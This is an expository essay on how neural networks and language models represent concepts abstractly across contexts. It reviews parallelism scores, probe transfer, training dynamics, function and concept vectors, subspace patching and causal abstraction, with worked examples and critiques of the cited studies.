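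Bernardi and colleagues proposed the definition in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (2020), using recordings from monkeys and simulations of artificial networks. They call a variable abstract if the directions that encode it in different contexts are parallel, so that a probe trained in one context also works in another. A variable can meet this definition whatever else the same neurons encode.

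### Decoding, generalisation and direction

Suppose we show a network red and blue squares and circles and want to know whether it represents shape independently of colour. *Decoding accuracy* is the accuracy of a shape probe trained on pictures of both colours and tested on new pictures of both colours. *Cross-condition generalisation* is the accuracy of a shape probe trained only on red pictures and tested on blue ones.

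The *abstraction score*, which Bernardi and colleagues call the parallelism score, needs no probe. Let *u* be the average vector for red squares minus the average for red circles, and let *v* be the same difference for the blue shapes. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

It is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

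These measurements can differ widely. In the toy table's column with context mixed in, cow minus horse on grass is at right angles to cow minus horse on the beach, so the score is 0. A probe trained on both surfaces still makes no mistakes.

High decoding accuracy is also weak evidence because, with enough dimensions, a probe can decode arbitrary groupings of the inputs. Suppose the inputs differ in three yes-or-no variables, which makes eight kinds of input and 35 ways to split them into two groups of four. If the average representations of the eight kinds lie at the corners of a cube, a flat cut can make only seven of those splits, including the three that correspond to the variables. If they are scattered irregularly in seven or more dimensions, a flat cut can make all 35. A probe would then find the 32 arbitrary groupings as easily as the three variables.

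### Shape and colour in one vector

Yang and colleagues analyse the smallest case in which the measurements come apart. Let *s* be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let *c* be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The average vector for each kind of picture is

*z* = *s*·*a* + *c*·*b* + *s*·*c*·*d*

where *a*, *b* and *d* are directions at right angles to each other. The part along *a* depends only on shape and the part along *b* only on colour. The part along *d* is an interaction, which is positive for red squares and blue circles and negative for the other two kinds.

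For red pictures, square minus circle is 2(*a* + *d*). For blue pictures it is 2(*a* − *d*). The colour part *b* cancels, since each subtraction compares two shapes of the same colour. The cosine between the two directions is therefore

score for shape = (|*a*|² − |*d*|²) / (|*a*|² + |*d*|²)

With |*a*|² = 1 and |*d*|² = 0.2, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. It stays at 0.67 whether |*b*|² is 0 or 100, although at 100 colour dominates the vector and is very easy to read. The shape becomes more abstract by this measure only if the interaction gets smaller or the shape part gets stronger, so removing the colour would make no difference.

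The score is useful mainly because it predicts how well a probe carries over to a new context. Yang and colleagues take the direction *u* from the red pictures as the probe. Around their midpoint, the averages for blue squares and blue circles lie half of |*v*| away on either side, and the probe sees only the part of that distance that lies along its own direction, which is |*v*| × score / 2. It makes a mistake when random variation between pictures exceeds this margin. If the variation follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ* along the probe, then

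error on blue ≈ Φ(−(|*v*| / 2*σ*) × score)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

In the table below, squares and circles of the same colour are always four standard deviations apart, so the error is Φ(−2 × score). The other columns are calculated from the same two-factor code, assuming probes that use the difference between class averages.

| Squared length of *a* | Squared length of *d* | Score | Error, red to red | Error, both colours to both | Error, red to blue |
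|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 2.3% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.3% | 7.9% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | −0.67 | 2.3% | 20.7% | 90.9% |

In the third row, a probe trained on red shapes would do no better than chance on blue ones, even though decoding accuracy is 92%. A researcher who measured only decoding accuracy might wrongly conclude that the network represents shape independently of colour.

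A score below zero means that the probe gives mostly wrong answers and would do well if they were reversed. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a classifier trained to tell from activity in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, whether a person's own position was on the left or the right of a screen. The classifier scored 0.73 when applied to the position of the prey the person had chosen, where chance is 0.5. It scored 0.32 for the prey the person had not chosen, and shuffled labels almost never gave a value so far from chance. The neurons seem to have encoded the position of the unchosen prey along the same axis as the person's own position, but in reverse.

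The formula may make transfer look easier than it is, because it recentres the blue pictures before applying the probe, by subtracting the midpoint between blue squares and blue circles. Suppose a network codes animal and surface on a single number, where a cow adds 1 and a horse subtracts 1, and grass adds 1 and sand subtracts 1. A cow on grass gets 2, a horse on grass 0, a cow on sand 0 and a horse on sand −2. Cow minus horse is 2 on both surfaces, so the score is a perfect 1, even though a horse on grass and a cow on sand get the same number and can't be told apart. Recentring separates them, because on each surface the cow is above the midpoint and the horse is below it. But finding the midpoint requires knowing that the pictures come from a new context and having a balanced sample of them, and neither is available when the probe is applied to the first picture of a cow on sand.

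The two-factor example avoids this problem because *b* is at right angles to *a* and *d*, so changing the colour does not move a picture along the probe. In a real network, changing the colour may move the picture along the probe, and a high score can then occur with poor transfer. It therefore makes sense to report both measures and whether the test recentred the samples.

### How training makes directions parallel

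An earlier result by other theorists implied that training leads to a perfect score in the end. Yang and colleagues wanted to explain why measured scores often rise, fall again and settle well below 1. Their main model is a network with one hidden layer and no thresholds, trained on equal numbers of all four kinds of picture. The inputs have a shape part and an interaction part, and so do the targets, which are the outputs that training demands. Let *ν*ₓ be the ratio |*d*|²/|*a*|² in the inputs and *ν*ᵧ the same ratio in the targets. After long training,

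final score = (1 − √(*ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ)) / (1 + √(*ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ))

For example, inputs with a ratio of 0.8 score only 0.11, and targets with a ratio of 0.05 score 0.90. The network ends up at 0.67.

The square root comes from how each part of the representation grows. While a part is small, it grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets. Once it is large, little error is left for it to remove, so its growth slows. Its squared length then becomes proportional to the square root of the product of those two strengths.

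In the example, the interaction at first grows at 4% of the rate of the shape part (0.8 × 0.05). If the initial weights are very small, the network therefore has almost only the shape part for a long time, with a score near 1, until the interaction grows enough to bring the score down towards 0.67. Larger initial weights lower the peak score. Two networks trained on the same data can therefore have very different scores if training stops early, even if they would eventually reach the same score.

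The law also quantifies how much the final score depends on the labels. If the targets give shape and colour as two separate answers, whoever designed the labels has already separated them. In that case, *ν*ᵧ is 0 and the final score is 1, however mixed the inputs are. If the targets instead treat the four combinations as four unrelated classes, shape and interaction are equally strong in the targets, and the same inputs lead to a score of only 0.06.

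Adding layers gives the targets more influence. With *L* hidden layers, the ratio in the last one tends to

*ν* = *ν*ₓ^(1/(*L*+1)) × *ν*ᵧ^(*L*/(*L*+1))

In the example, the final score rises from 0.67 with one hidden layer to 0.84 with four and 0.88 with nine. The layers in between have intermediate scores, so the representation becomes more parallel step by step. Adding layers raises the score only if the targets have a higher score than the inputs. If the targets had a lower score, extra layers would reduce it.

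Real networks also contain nonlinearities, such as the threshold that replaces negative numbers with zero (usually called ReLU). Yang and colleagues prove that in very wide layers, this threshold and one other common type can never raise a positive score and generally lower it. The reason is easier to see with similarities between pictures. In the two-factor case, the score equals

(similarity of same shape, different colour − similarity of neither the same) / (similarity of both the same − similarity of same colour, different shape)

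In a perfect code where shape and colour are equally strong, pictures that share both have a similarity of 1, those that share one have 0, and those that share neither have −1, so the score is (0 + 1)/(1 − 0) = 1. After the threshold, the formula for wide layers gives similarities of 1, 0.32 and 0, and the score drops to 0.32/0.68, or 0.47. The score falls because the threshold compresses differences between dissimilar pictures more than differences between similar ones, and the top of the fraction compares only dissimilar pictures. The next layer's weights can realign the directions, so scores can still rise with depth.

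Thresholds also change the effect of training. In a simplified symmetrical case, targets without interaction lead to a perfect score only if the shape part of the inputs is at least as strong as their interaction part. The inputs matter more and the targets less than in a network without thresholds.

Recordings from animals suggest that learning can also align directions in brains. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compared how single cells distinguished two contexts across two sets of coloured stimuli. Early in learning, a cell's preference in one set did not predict its preference in the other (correlation −0.15, not significant). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a classifier trained on one set also worked on the other.

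### Tests on trained networks

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 3dshapes, a collection of computer-drawn objects in simple rooms. They trained small image networks on red and blue cubes and spheres, with 20 random starts for each setting, while floor colour, wall colour, size and orientation varied at random. As predicted, larger initial weights led to a lower peak score, networks with eight blocks of layers ended with higher scores than networks with two, and the score rose from block to block within the deepest network. But they built the training targets from the shape, colour and interaction parts in the theory, so the results are stronger evidence about the theory's predictions than about ordinary training.

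They also looked at two large open pretrained models. They replaced the nonlinearity in one layer with the identity function, then measured the score just after that layer. In DINOv3, an image transformer with 24 blocks, this replacement raised the score for shape on 4,000 images from 3dshapes or left it the same at every block. In the unmodified model, the score tended to be higher in later blocks.

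The test on Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, used 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish, with 80 translated word pairs each (*water* and *agua*, *red* and *rojo*). If the model represents language separately from meaning, the direction from English to Spanish should be the same for every word. Replacing the nonlinearity in the last block raised the average score from 0.207 to 0.242, with increases for all 18 pairs. A probe trained to distinguish the two languages on 40 word pairs was 94.4% accurate on the other 40 before the change and 95.3% after it. Its accuracy fell for only one pair of languages, French and Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%. The effect is consistent but small, and the probe had little room to improve.

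The score is only 0.207, despite an accuracy of 94%, because it compares individual word pairs rather than averages of many words. Suppose each English–Spanish difference is a shared direction plus a component specific to the word, and these components are unrelated to each other. The shared direction then makes up about a fifth of the squared length. Averaging 40 pairs cancels most of the word-specific part, and two such averages would have a score of about 0.91. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the researchers averaged over similar numbers of instances.

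Yang and colleagues also expected from the theory that directions would be more parallel at later stages of the brain's visual system. They used public recordings from macaques to compare boats, tables, fruits and animals, which differ in whether they are natural and whether they have limbs. The recordings came from 88 sites in V4, an intermediate region, and 88 in IT, a later one. The score was 0.68 higher in IT for both properties. A probe for limbs, trained on one pair of categories and tested on the other, was 60% accurate in IT and 37% accurate in V4. For naturalness, the accuracies were 66% and 39%. Transfer was therefore far from perfect in IT and worse than guessing in V4.

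This fits well with the 2016 results of Hong and colleagues, who found that an object's position and size are easier to read at later stages of visual processing, as they are in the deepest layers of networks. If both results hold, category directions become more parallel over the same stages where position and size become easier to read. That is hard to reconcile with the filtering view, whereas the separable view predicts that the two can happen together.

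The theory's most important limit is that it assumes equal numbers of all four combinations, so it doesn't cover the case that started this discussion, in which most of the cows stand on grass. It also assumes exactly two yes-or-no variables, with shape, colour and interaction parts at right angles, and an output layer that is always the best one for the current representation. When Yang and colleagues dropped the last assumption in a simulation, the score changed differently early in training, but the two versions were close later.

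### A hidden rule in a guessing game

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* applies the same measures to a variable that never appears in the input. People and language models played a game with four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq". On each turn, the player saw one word and answered left or right, earning $25 or $5 if correct. Every 15 to 32 turns, the correct answer for every word flipped without warning. A player who learns each word separately gets each one wrong once after a flip, but a player who has worked out that there are two rules can tell from a single mistake that all four answers have changed.

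The researchers counted a session as showing inference if the player did better than chance on the next new word after a flip was revealed. People met this standard much more often than the models, and only 16.2% of sessions with the untuned open-weight models met it. In the sessions that showed inference, accuracy recovered after one mistake to more than 90% in people and about 80% in models.

The variable of interest is the rule, and the word is the context in which it applies (the study itself uses "context" for the rule). The researchers measured how well the models' activity represented each, just before the models answered:

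| What the probe reads | Measure | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Decoding accuracy | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| The rule | Cross-condition generalisation | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| The rule | Abstraction score | 0.407 | 0.495 |
| The word | Decoding accuracy | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| The word | Cross-condition generalisation | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| The word | Abstraction score | 0.954 | 0.966 |

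The rule became more abstract with inference, but the word did not become harder to decode. If the network had reached the rule by filtering out the words, the values in the lower half of the table should have fallen. The rule's abstraction increased most in the later layers, whereas the word was already easy to decode in the early ones.

A parallelism score of about 0.5 can be enough for roughly 85% transfer accuracy. With classes four standard deviations apart, the probe formula gives 84% at a score of 0.495.

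Some of the difference between sessions in the table may reflect which models the sessions came from rather than what happened within them. Larger models tended to represent the rule more abstractly, and they also showed inference more often. The correlation between the logarithm of a model's size and its share of sessions with inference was 0.83.

Two training experiments address this. In the first, the researchers trained the models to continue transcripts of the game that used other words and turn orders. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, and the score for the rule, averaged over all layers, rose from 0.481 to 0.638, although the training was not designed to make directions parallel. In the second, they trained the models only to make the directions for rule, answer and reward parallel across conditions, without training them to predict any text. The share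 of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%. Applying this training only to the later layers raised accuracy on the first new word after a flip by 21 percentage points, while applying it only to the early layers raised accuracy by 5 points, which was not significant.

That is better evidence than a correlation. But computing the rule's direction requires knowing which rule is in force on each turn, so the training also gave the models information that the game withholds. Part of their improvement may have come from learning to tell the two rules apart, rather than from the directions becoming parallel. Parallel directions also can't fully explain inference. The geometric training raised the score in the later layers to as much as 0.87, above the average of 0.638 after training on transcripts, yet it produced far fewer sessions with inference.

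### Context moves each word differently

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found that a change of context shifts different concepts differently in 23 language models from six families. The separable view suggests that it would shift every concept by the same amount in the same direction. To test this, they put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence ("Thinking of the following concept: …") and into five others that each brought out a particular aspect, such as the word's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. They then subtracted each word's vector in the neutral sentence from its vector in each of the other sentences. If the shift were uniform, the difference for a given sentence would be the same for every word.

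The shifts that context produced varied systematically between words in both length and direction. Words with many near neighbours in meaning moved less, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.32 in the four models for which Hu and colleagues give details. Concrete words strayed less from the average direction than abstract ones (−0.21 to −0.41). The pattern of which words move alike in one model also helped to predict how unseen words would move in another. So a model that treated context as one fixed vector for all words would lose information, not just noise.

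But their measurements also contain evidence of a large shared shift. The mean squared angle between a word's movement and the average movement was between 0.43 and 0.75 square radians, or a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees. If the movements were unrelated, this angle would be close to 90 degrees in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the words' individual deviations from the average are unrelated, two words' movements would have a cosine of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Hu and colleagues stress that no single direction dominates, because the largest component explained only 7 to 15% of the variance. But this kind of analysis normally subtracts the average first, so the figure measures how words differ from the shared shift, not how large that shift is.

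More importantly, the movement of words doesn't measure how abstract the words are. In the two-factor example, changing a square from red to blue moves it by −2(*b* + *d*), and changing a circle moves it by −2(*b* − *d*). The cosine between these movements is

(|*b*|² − |*d*|²) / (|*b*|² + |*d*|²)

which is the score for colour. It compares the interaction with the colour part, whereas the score for shape compares it with the shape part. If |*a*|² = 10, |*b*|² = 0.3 and |*d*|² = 0.1, the movements have a cosine of only 0.5, but the score for shape is 0.98. Context would then move squares and circles in clearly different directions, and a probe for shape would hardly notice, because both movements are small compared with the distance between the shapes.

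The findings therefore rule out exact separability, in which every word moves in the same way, but they don't show how far a model's representations fall short of it. A direct test would compare the direction from *hammer* to *banana* across the six sentences. Hu and colleagues suggest that concepts stay stable because their relations to each other remain consistent. Their evidence is mostly that different models arrange the words alike in the same context, which doesn't show that one model arranges them alike in different contexts.

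Some of the variation may also be content that a good representation should have. If a question about sensory properties leads a model to add *yellow* to "banana" and *loud* to "siren", the representations of the two words move in different directions, but each word can still be as easy to identify as before. This interaction between word and context does harm only when it changes what a probe would use to tell the words apart. The contexts in this study were chosen to change which properties of a word matter, so they probably produce more useful interaction than a change of background or typeface would.

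### Whether this is still invariance

A separable representation as a whole fails the strict definition modelled on Frege, but part of it can still meet that definition. In the two-factor example, that part is the component of *z* along *a*, whose value *s*|*a*| depends only on shape.

That is less impressive than it seems, because it is also true in the third row of the table of errors, where the score is 0, and in the fourth, where it is negative. The part along *a* is still there however strong the interaction is. With only two shapes and two colours, almost any arrangement of the four averages in a space of many dimensions has some part that meets the definition. Anyone who has examples of every combination can find it, as Kirichenko and colleagues did by retraining the last layer. A high score means that one can also find it from examples in a single context. The strict definition doesn't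 require this kind of learning, which a child needs in order to recognise a cow on a beach after seeing cows only in fields. It is close to what Locke and Hume were trying to explain.

A perfect score also doesn't guarantee that any part of the representation is invariant. The single-number code scored 1, but it represented both a cow on sand and a horse on grass as 0. The directions were parallel, but changing the surface moved the representation along the same line that distinguished the animals. Full separability requires both parallel directions and a context that moves the representation along a different line.

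Separability still requires invariance, but only of part of the representation, and it adds that this part must be possible to find without seeing every context. There are good reasons not to require invariance of the whole, since tasks such as answering in the language of the question need the context. The case for giving up invariance of the part is weaker. A researcher can recentre the samples for each new context, but a network normally applies the same weights and thresholds to every input. For its later layers to treat a cow on a beach as a cow, the value they receive must fall on the same side of the threshold as it does for a cow on grass.

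## Whether the context-independent representation drives what the model does

A representation of *cow* that stays the same on grass and on sand affects a network's answers only if later layers use it. Suppose a network's last representation consists of three numbers. The first is 1 for a cow and −1 for a horse, whatever the surface. The second has the same values on grass but is 0 otherwise, and the third has them on sand but is 0 otherwise. The network ignores the first number and answers "cow" if the sum of the other two is positive.

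| Picture | Any surface | Grass only | Sand only | Total that sets the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Horse on grass | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cow on sand | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Horse on sand | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

This network labels all four pictures correctly. A probe would easily find the first number, which doesn't vary with the surface, but setting that number to zero changes no answer. The two numbers that determine the answer are each tied to one surface. In those two, cow minus horse is (2, 0) on grass and (0, 2) on sand, so the directions are at right angles and the abstraction score is 0. A network can therefore contain a context-independent representation of a concept but use context-dependent ones to produce its answers.

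### Function vectors

Language models can often work out a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry this information. For each task, they averaged each head's output over intact prompts, then patched these averages, one head at a time, into prompts whose example answers they had shuffled. They kept the heads that most increased the probability of the correct answer, on average, across many tasks. The sum of those heads' average outputs for a task is that task's *function vector*. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they used only ten of the 448 heads.

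Given a single word and no examples, GPT-J performed the intended task 5.5% of the time on average over six tasks, such as giving the antonym or the capital city. Adding the task's function vector about a third of the way through the network raised this to 57.5%. For Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The tests used only words that the model handled correctly when it had ten examples. The effect fell sharply when the researchers added the vector in late layers, which suggests that the vector starts a computation rather than containing the answer.

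Todd and colleagues also tried 20 other prompt layouts, and adding function vectors still raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%. The antonym vector also worked on unfinished sentences. It raised the share of continuations that contained the opposite word from 0.3% to 67.7% after *When I think of the word "x", it usually means*. They concluded that function vectors are robust to changes in context. But the 20 layouts differed only in the prefixes and separators around the examples. The tests show that one vector works in many contexts, but they don't show that a model produces the same vector in each of them.

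### Finding heads by similarity instead

Opiełka and colleagues tested whether a model produces the same vector. They used seven relations (antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural), with 50 prompts for each relation in each of three formats, or 1,050 prompts in total. They ran these through two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two of Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion). Like Todd and colleagues, they selected function-vector heads by patching, but they averaged the effects over all three formats.

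They selected a second set of heads by *representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience that doesn't use the model's answers. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. The head's score is the rank correlation between these similarities and an ideal pattern, which has a 1 for every pair with the same relation, whatever the format, and a 0 for every other pair. The sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads is a *concept vector*.

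A head can score high without being invariant to format, because about a third of the pairs that share a relation also share a format. A head that grouped prompts by relation only within each format would still score 0.54. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, the concept vectors group the prompts by relation across formats, whereas the function vectors group them by format.

The top five heads for patching and the top five for similarity did not overlap in any of the four models. Two unrelated rankings would be expected to give the same result, since Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads. In that model, the two top-100 lists shared six heads, while random lists would share about two. So a head's invariance is related to its effect on the answer, but too weakly to predict it well.

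Patching within a format might favour heads that are specific to that format. To check this, Opiełka and colleagues took a head's average activation on prompts in one format and inserted it into corrupted prompts in another. In each of the six pairings of formats, the five strongest heads included between one and four of the top function-vector heads and none of the top concept-vector heads.

### How tied to format the function vectors are

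Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Within one type of format, they had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts covered seven relations. The average for concept vectors was 0.55, so they also carry some information about the format. The vectors still clustered by format when the multiple-choice prompts asked for a word instead of a letter, so the kind of answer the model is about to produce does not explain the clustering.

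The reported cosines show that the format dominates function vectors, but they don't establish what Opiełka and colleagues infer, that function vectors contain no representation of the relation that is linearly accessible in every format. Suppose each vector is the sum of one part for the relation and one for the format, all at right angles to each other, and that the format part accounts for 90% of the squared length. Two prompts with the same format and different relations then have a cosine of 0.90, while two with the same relation and different formats are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.10. Yet antonym minus synonym is exactly the same direction in every format, so the abstraction score is 1. Testing whether the relation is entangled with the format would require subtracting each format's average vector before computing the cosines, or comparing differences between relations.

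The steering experiments show how this dominance affects a model's output. Before steering, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation in the prompt that mixes English antonyms with French translations and ends with *salty*. The table gives the largest increases in probability, in percentage points, produced by adding antonym vectors from each format.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
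|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | *sweet* +56 | *sweet* +49 |
| Open-ended, French | *su* +31, *dou* +27 | *sweet* +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | *sweet* +35 |

The function vector from French prompts raised the probability of the beginnings of French words for "sweet" (*sucré*, *doux*). The one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the opening bracket of answers such as "(b)", and did not raise that of any other word or symbol by more than about one percentage point. Function vectors from Spanish prompts favoured French words almost as strongly as those from French prompts did, so they seem to carry a general foreign-language signal. This bias towards French was substantial only in the two larger models.

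Even when concept vectors steer the model, the prompt seems to determine the language of its answer. In another test, the prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations and ended with *vivo* ("alive"). Concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards the Spanish antonym, *muerto*, rather than an English word.

The *salty* example is a favourable case because the researchers had tuned the steering strength and the number of heads on antonym prompts, and the table uses the layer where each vector worked best. Averaged over many prompts, concept vectors had smaller effects than function vectors whenever the source format matched the test, but their effects were more consistent across formats. The researchers also multiplied the vectors by 10 in Llama 3.1 70B, which shows that the model responds to an enlarged concept vector, but not that the vector has much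 influence at its normal size.

Concept vectors also had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples, whereas function vectors can make a model perform a task without any. Concept vectors did work in the mixed prompts, which already contained antonyms. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that concept vectors, unlike function vectors, can only strengthen a task already present in the prompt.

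### Whether the concept heads are idle

Patching tests whether restoring a head repairs a damaged run. A head that fails this test might still be needed in an undamaged run, and testing that requires removing it. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) removed heads from 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete abstract patterns of words or symbols, such as one with the form AAABAAA, where the correct next item is B. The researchers ranked the heads separately by patching and by similarity. They then removed more and more heads from the top of each list and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random heads.

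Removing the heads at the top of the patching list did the most damage, peaking at 42.6 percentage points more than random removal with 12.5% of the heads removed. For the concept heads, the extra damage peaked at 20.7 points, with 19.5% removed. Averaged over the first 30% of heads removed, removing concept heads did more damage than random removal in all 17 models, so the concept heads have some effect on what the models do. But 19.5% of the heads in Llama 3.1 70B is about a thousand, far more than the five in a concept vector, and a list that long probably includes many heads that matter for other reasons. The random sets also didn't match the selected heads' layers, so some of the extra damage may come from where the heads are located.

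Another experiment by Pinier and colleagues shows that a model can keep information about a concept and still do worse at the task. Removing 130 heads in Llama 3.1 70B that attend mainly to the repeated symbols in a pattern lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 65.0%. After the removal, a classifier that had been trained beforehand on the outputs of later concept heads still identified the pattern in every trial.

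Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations for the division between the two kinds of head. Concept heads might detect the relation in the examples, and function-vector heads might then apply it in the required format. Or concept heads might belong to a backup circuit, which partly duplicates the usual mechanism and matters mainly when that mechanism fails. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extended the search for function vectors from examples to other kinds of prompt, and Opiełka and colleagues cite it as evidence that models have several separate mechanisms for representing a task.

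If the concept heads detect the concept and the function-vector heads then execute the task, that would explain why the concept heads are less specific to a format. But if the function-vector heads use the concept heads' output, adding a concept vector to a prompt without examples should start the task, and it hardly does. Both kinds of head also occur in similar layers, which limits how much one can use the other's output. Execution may still require both a signal from the concept heads and the examples themselves.

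If the concept heads are a backup circuit that contributes only after the usual heads have failed, that would explain why patching doesn't find them. But a backup should be able to start the task on its own, and the model should not need it while the usual heads are intact. The removal experiment suggests that the model does need the concept heads even then, although the number of heads involved makes this weak evidence. I think detection and execution is somewhat more likely, but nobody seems to have run the decisive test, which is to change the concept heads and measure whether the function-vector heads change in response.

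### A subspace that persists and that the model uses

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion from Opiełka and colleagues. It reports a representation that persists across contexts and that models use to reach their answers. In the main task, a reverse dictionary, the prompt contained up to 48 descriptions with their matching words, followed by a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and the model had to give the word (*moon*). With 24 examples, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right word 88% of the time.

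The researchers looked for a *subspace*, a set of directions in the activation vector, in which the differences between the query concepts stay the same from layer to layer. In Llama 3.1 70B they found one with about 1,180 of the model's 8,192 dimensions, running from layer 38 to layer 79. They then patched only the part of the vector inside this subspace:

*h* ← *h*(corrupted) + *P*[*h*(clean) − *h*(corrupted)]

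where *P* keeps whatever lies in the subspace and removes the rest. When they had mismatched the descriptions in the examples, patching at the best layer recovered 91% of the loss in the log probability of the correct word. It recovered 88% when they had mismatched the words and 98% when they had replaced the query.

Removing the subspace at the most sensitive layers lowered the log probability by more than 1, so the probability fell to less than 37% of its previous value. Keeping only the subspace left performance nearly unchanged in most layers. The model therefore uses information in this subspace, although removing it at any one layer only partly impairs performance.

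Random subspaces of the same size had much smaller effects, but that is a lenient comparison. The researchers chose their subspace because the concepts differ there, so it should contain far more of what distinguishes *moon* from *raisin* than a random one. The results are therefore stronger evidence of where the information is than of whether it has a special, abstract format.

Xu and colleagues found evidence for persistence by changing the examples. They took the difference between the representations of two concepts with one set of examples and added it to the representation of a concept with another set. At the best layer, this shifted the log odds towards the intended word by 17.1, nearly as much as a difference taken from the same set. Before adding the difference, however, they applied a rotation, learned from other concepts, to line up the subspaces for the two sets.

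Because the test includes a rotation, the toy network with surface-specific numbers would also pass it. A quarter turn changes its cow-minus-horse direction on grass, (2, 0), into the one on sand, (0, 2), and adding (0, 2) to a horse on sand produces a cow. Success after a rotation shows that the concepts keep the same arrangement relative to each other, not that each keeps the same direction. The subspaces did overlap more as the number of examples grew, which is some evidence that the directions are stable too.

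| | Opiełka and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the representation stands for | The relation, such as antonym | The concept that answers the query, such as *moon* |
| What changes in the context | Question format and language | The set of examples |
| What the researchers change | Single heads, or the sum of a few | A large part of the vector that all components write to |
| Models | Four, with 7 to 72 billion parameters | Six, with 3 to 70 billion parameters |
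| Differences with size | No shared top-five head at any size; a bias towards French mainly in the larger models | Clearest at 70 billion; at 3 billion, random subspaces often did as well |

The two studies are compatible. Both tested antonyms in Llama 3.1 70B, so a difference in models or relations can't explain why their results differ, but they varied different things. A representation can stay the same across sets of English examples and still change when the question becomes multiple choice. The subspace also receives the output of many heads, possibly including function-vector heads, so it can drive the answer even if the most invariant heads contribute little to it. The studies would conflict only if the subspace from open-ended prompts also worked in multiple-choice prompts without a new rotation.

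Lindsey and colleagues moved features for opposites between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These features were general across languages, and moving them changed the model's answer, so the division between concept and function vectors does not show that general representations always have a weak effect on output.

### What it takes to compute over a representation

These experiments change something inside a model and observe the output, but they leave open when a change in the output entitles anyone to say that the model computes with a concept. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from three conditions for a state in a network to represent a property in a task:

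- *Information*: the state carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the state can be wrong about the property.

The invariant number in the toy network fully meets only the first condition, because the network's answer never depends on it. Function vectors meet the conditions better. They carry information about the relation, patching shows that the model uses the attention heads they are built from, and inserting the antonym vector during a translation task gives the model the wrong relation. Concept vectors carry this information in a more general form, but the evidence that models use them at their normal strength is much weaker.

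Geiger and colleagues define what it means for a network to use a representation by comparing the network with a simpler model of the computation. In their example task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The simple model has one variable for whether the first pair matches, one for whether the second pair matches, and an output that compares the two. In a small network built for this task, two hidden units can together serve as the first variable. For inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, they compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), which are equal only if the inputs match.

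The simple model is a *causal abstraction* of the network if interventions on the two have corresponding results. Suppose the first pair differs, and someone sets both hidden units to zero, as if the pair matched. The network should then give the answer that the simple model gives when someone sets its first variable to "match". In symbols, with *L* for the network, *H* for the simple model, *τ* for the translation of states and *ω* for the translation of interventions,

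*τ*(result of *L* under intervention *i*) = result of *H* under intervention *ω*(*i*)

for every intervention *i* in the chosen set. Geiger and colleagues take this kind of correspondence to be necessary for a network to implement a computation.

Causal abstraction is a relation between a network and a simpler description of it, whereas in abstraction of a concept, the network's own representation generalises over contexts. For example, a simple model with one variable, *cow or horse*, is a causal abstraction of the toy network, because one can translate the grass and sand numbers together into that variable. But it is the translation that groups the two numbers. Until the network adds them, it has no single number that both represents cows on every surface and affects its answer. A causal abstraction can also have a variable as specific as *antonym in a multiple-choice question*.

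The choice of translation is also the main difficulty for the theory. Suppose a system separately computes whether the first pair matches and the final answer, then copies the final answer to its output. One could still define "the second pair matches" as "the first result agrees with the final answer" and find interventions that correspond to changing it, although the system never compares the second pair on its own. Geiger and colleagues report a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, if any translation is allowed, then under modest assumptions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task.

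One response is to allow only simple translations, such as linear ones. Geiger and colleagues defend this partly by appealing to generalisation. If a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces by the simple method, the same method should work for pairs of arrows. If it fails there, the child's internal state represented sameness only within a limited domain. A good translation should therefore predict what a system does with inputs that weren't used to find the translation, and a contrived one probably won't.

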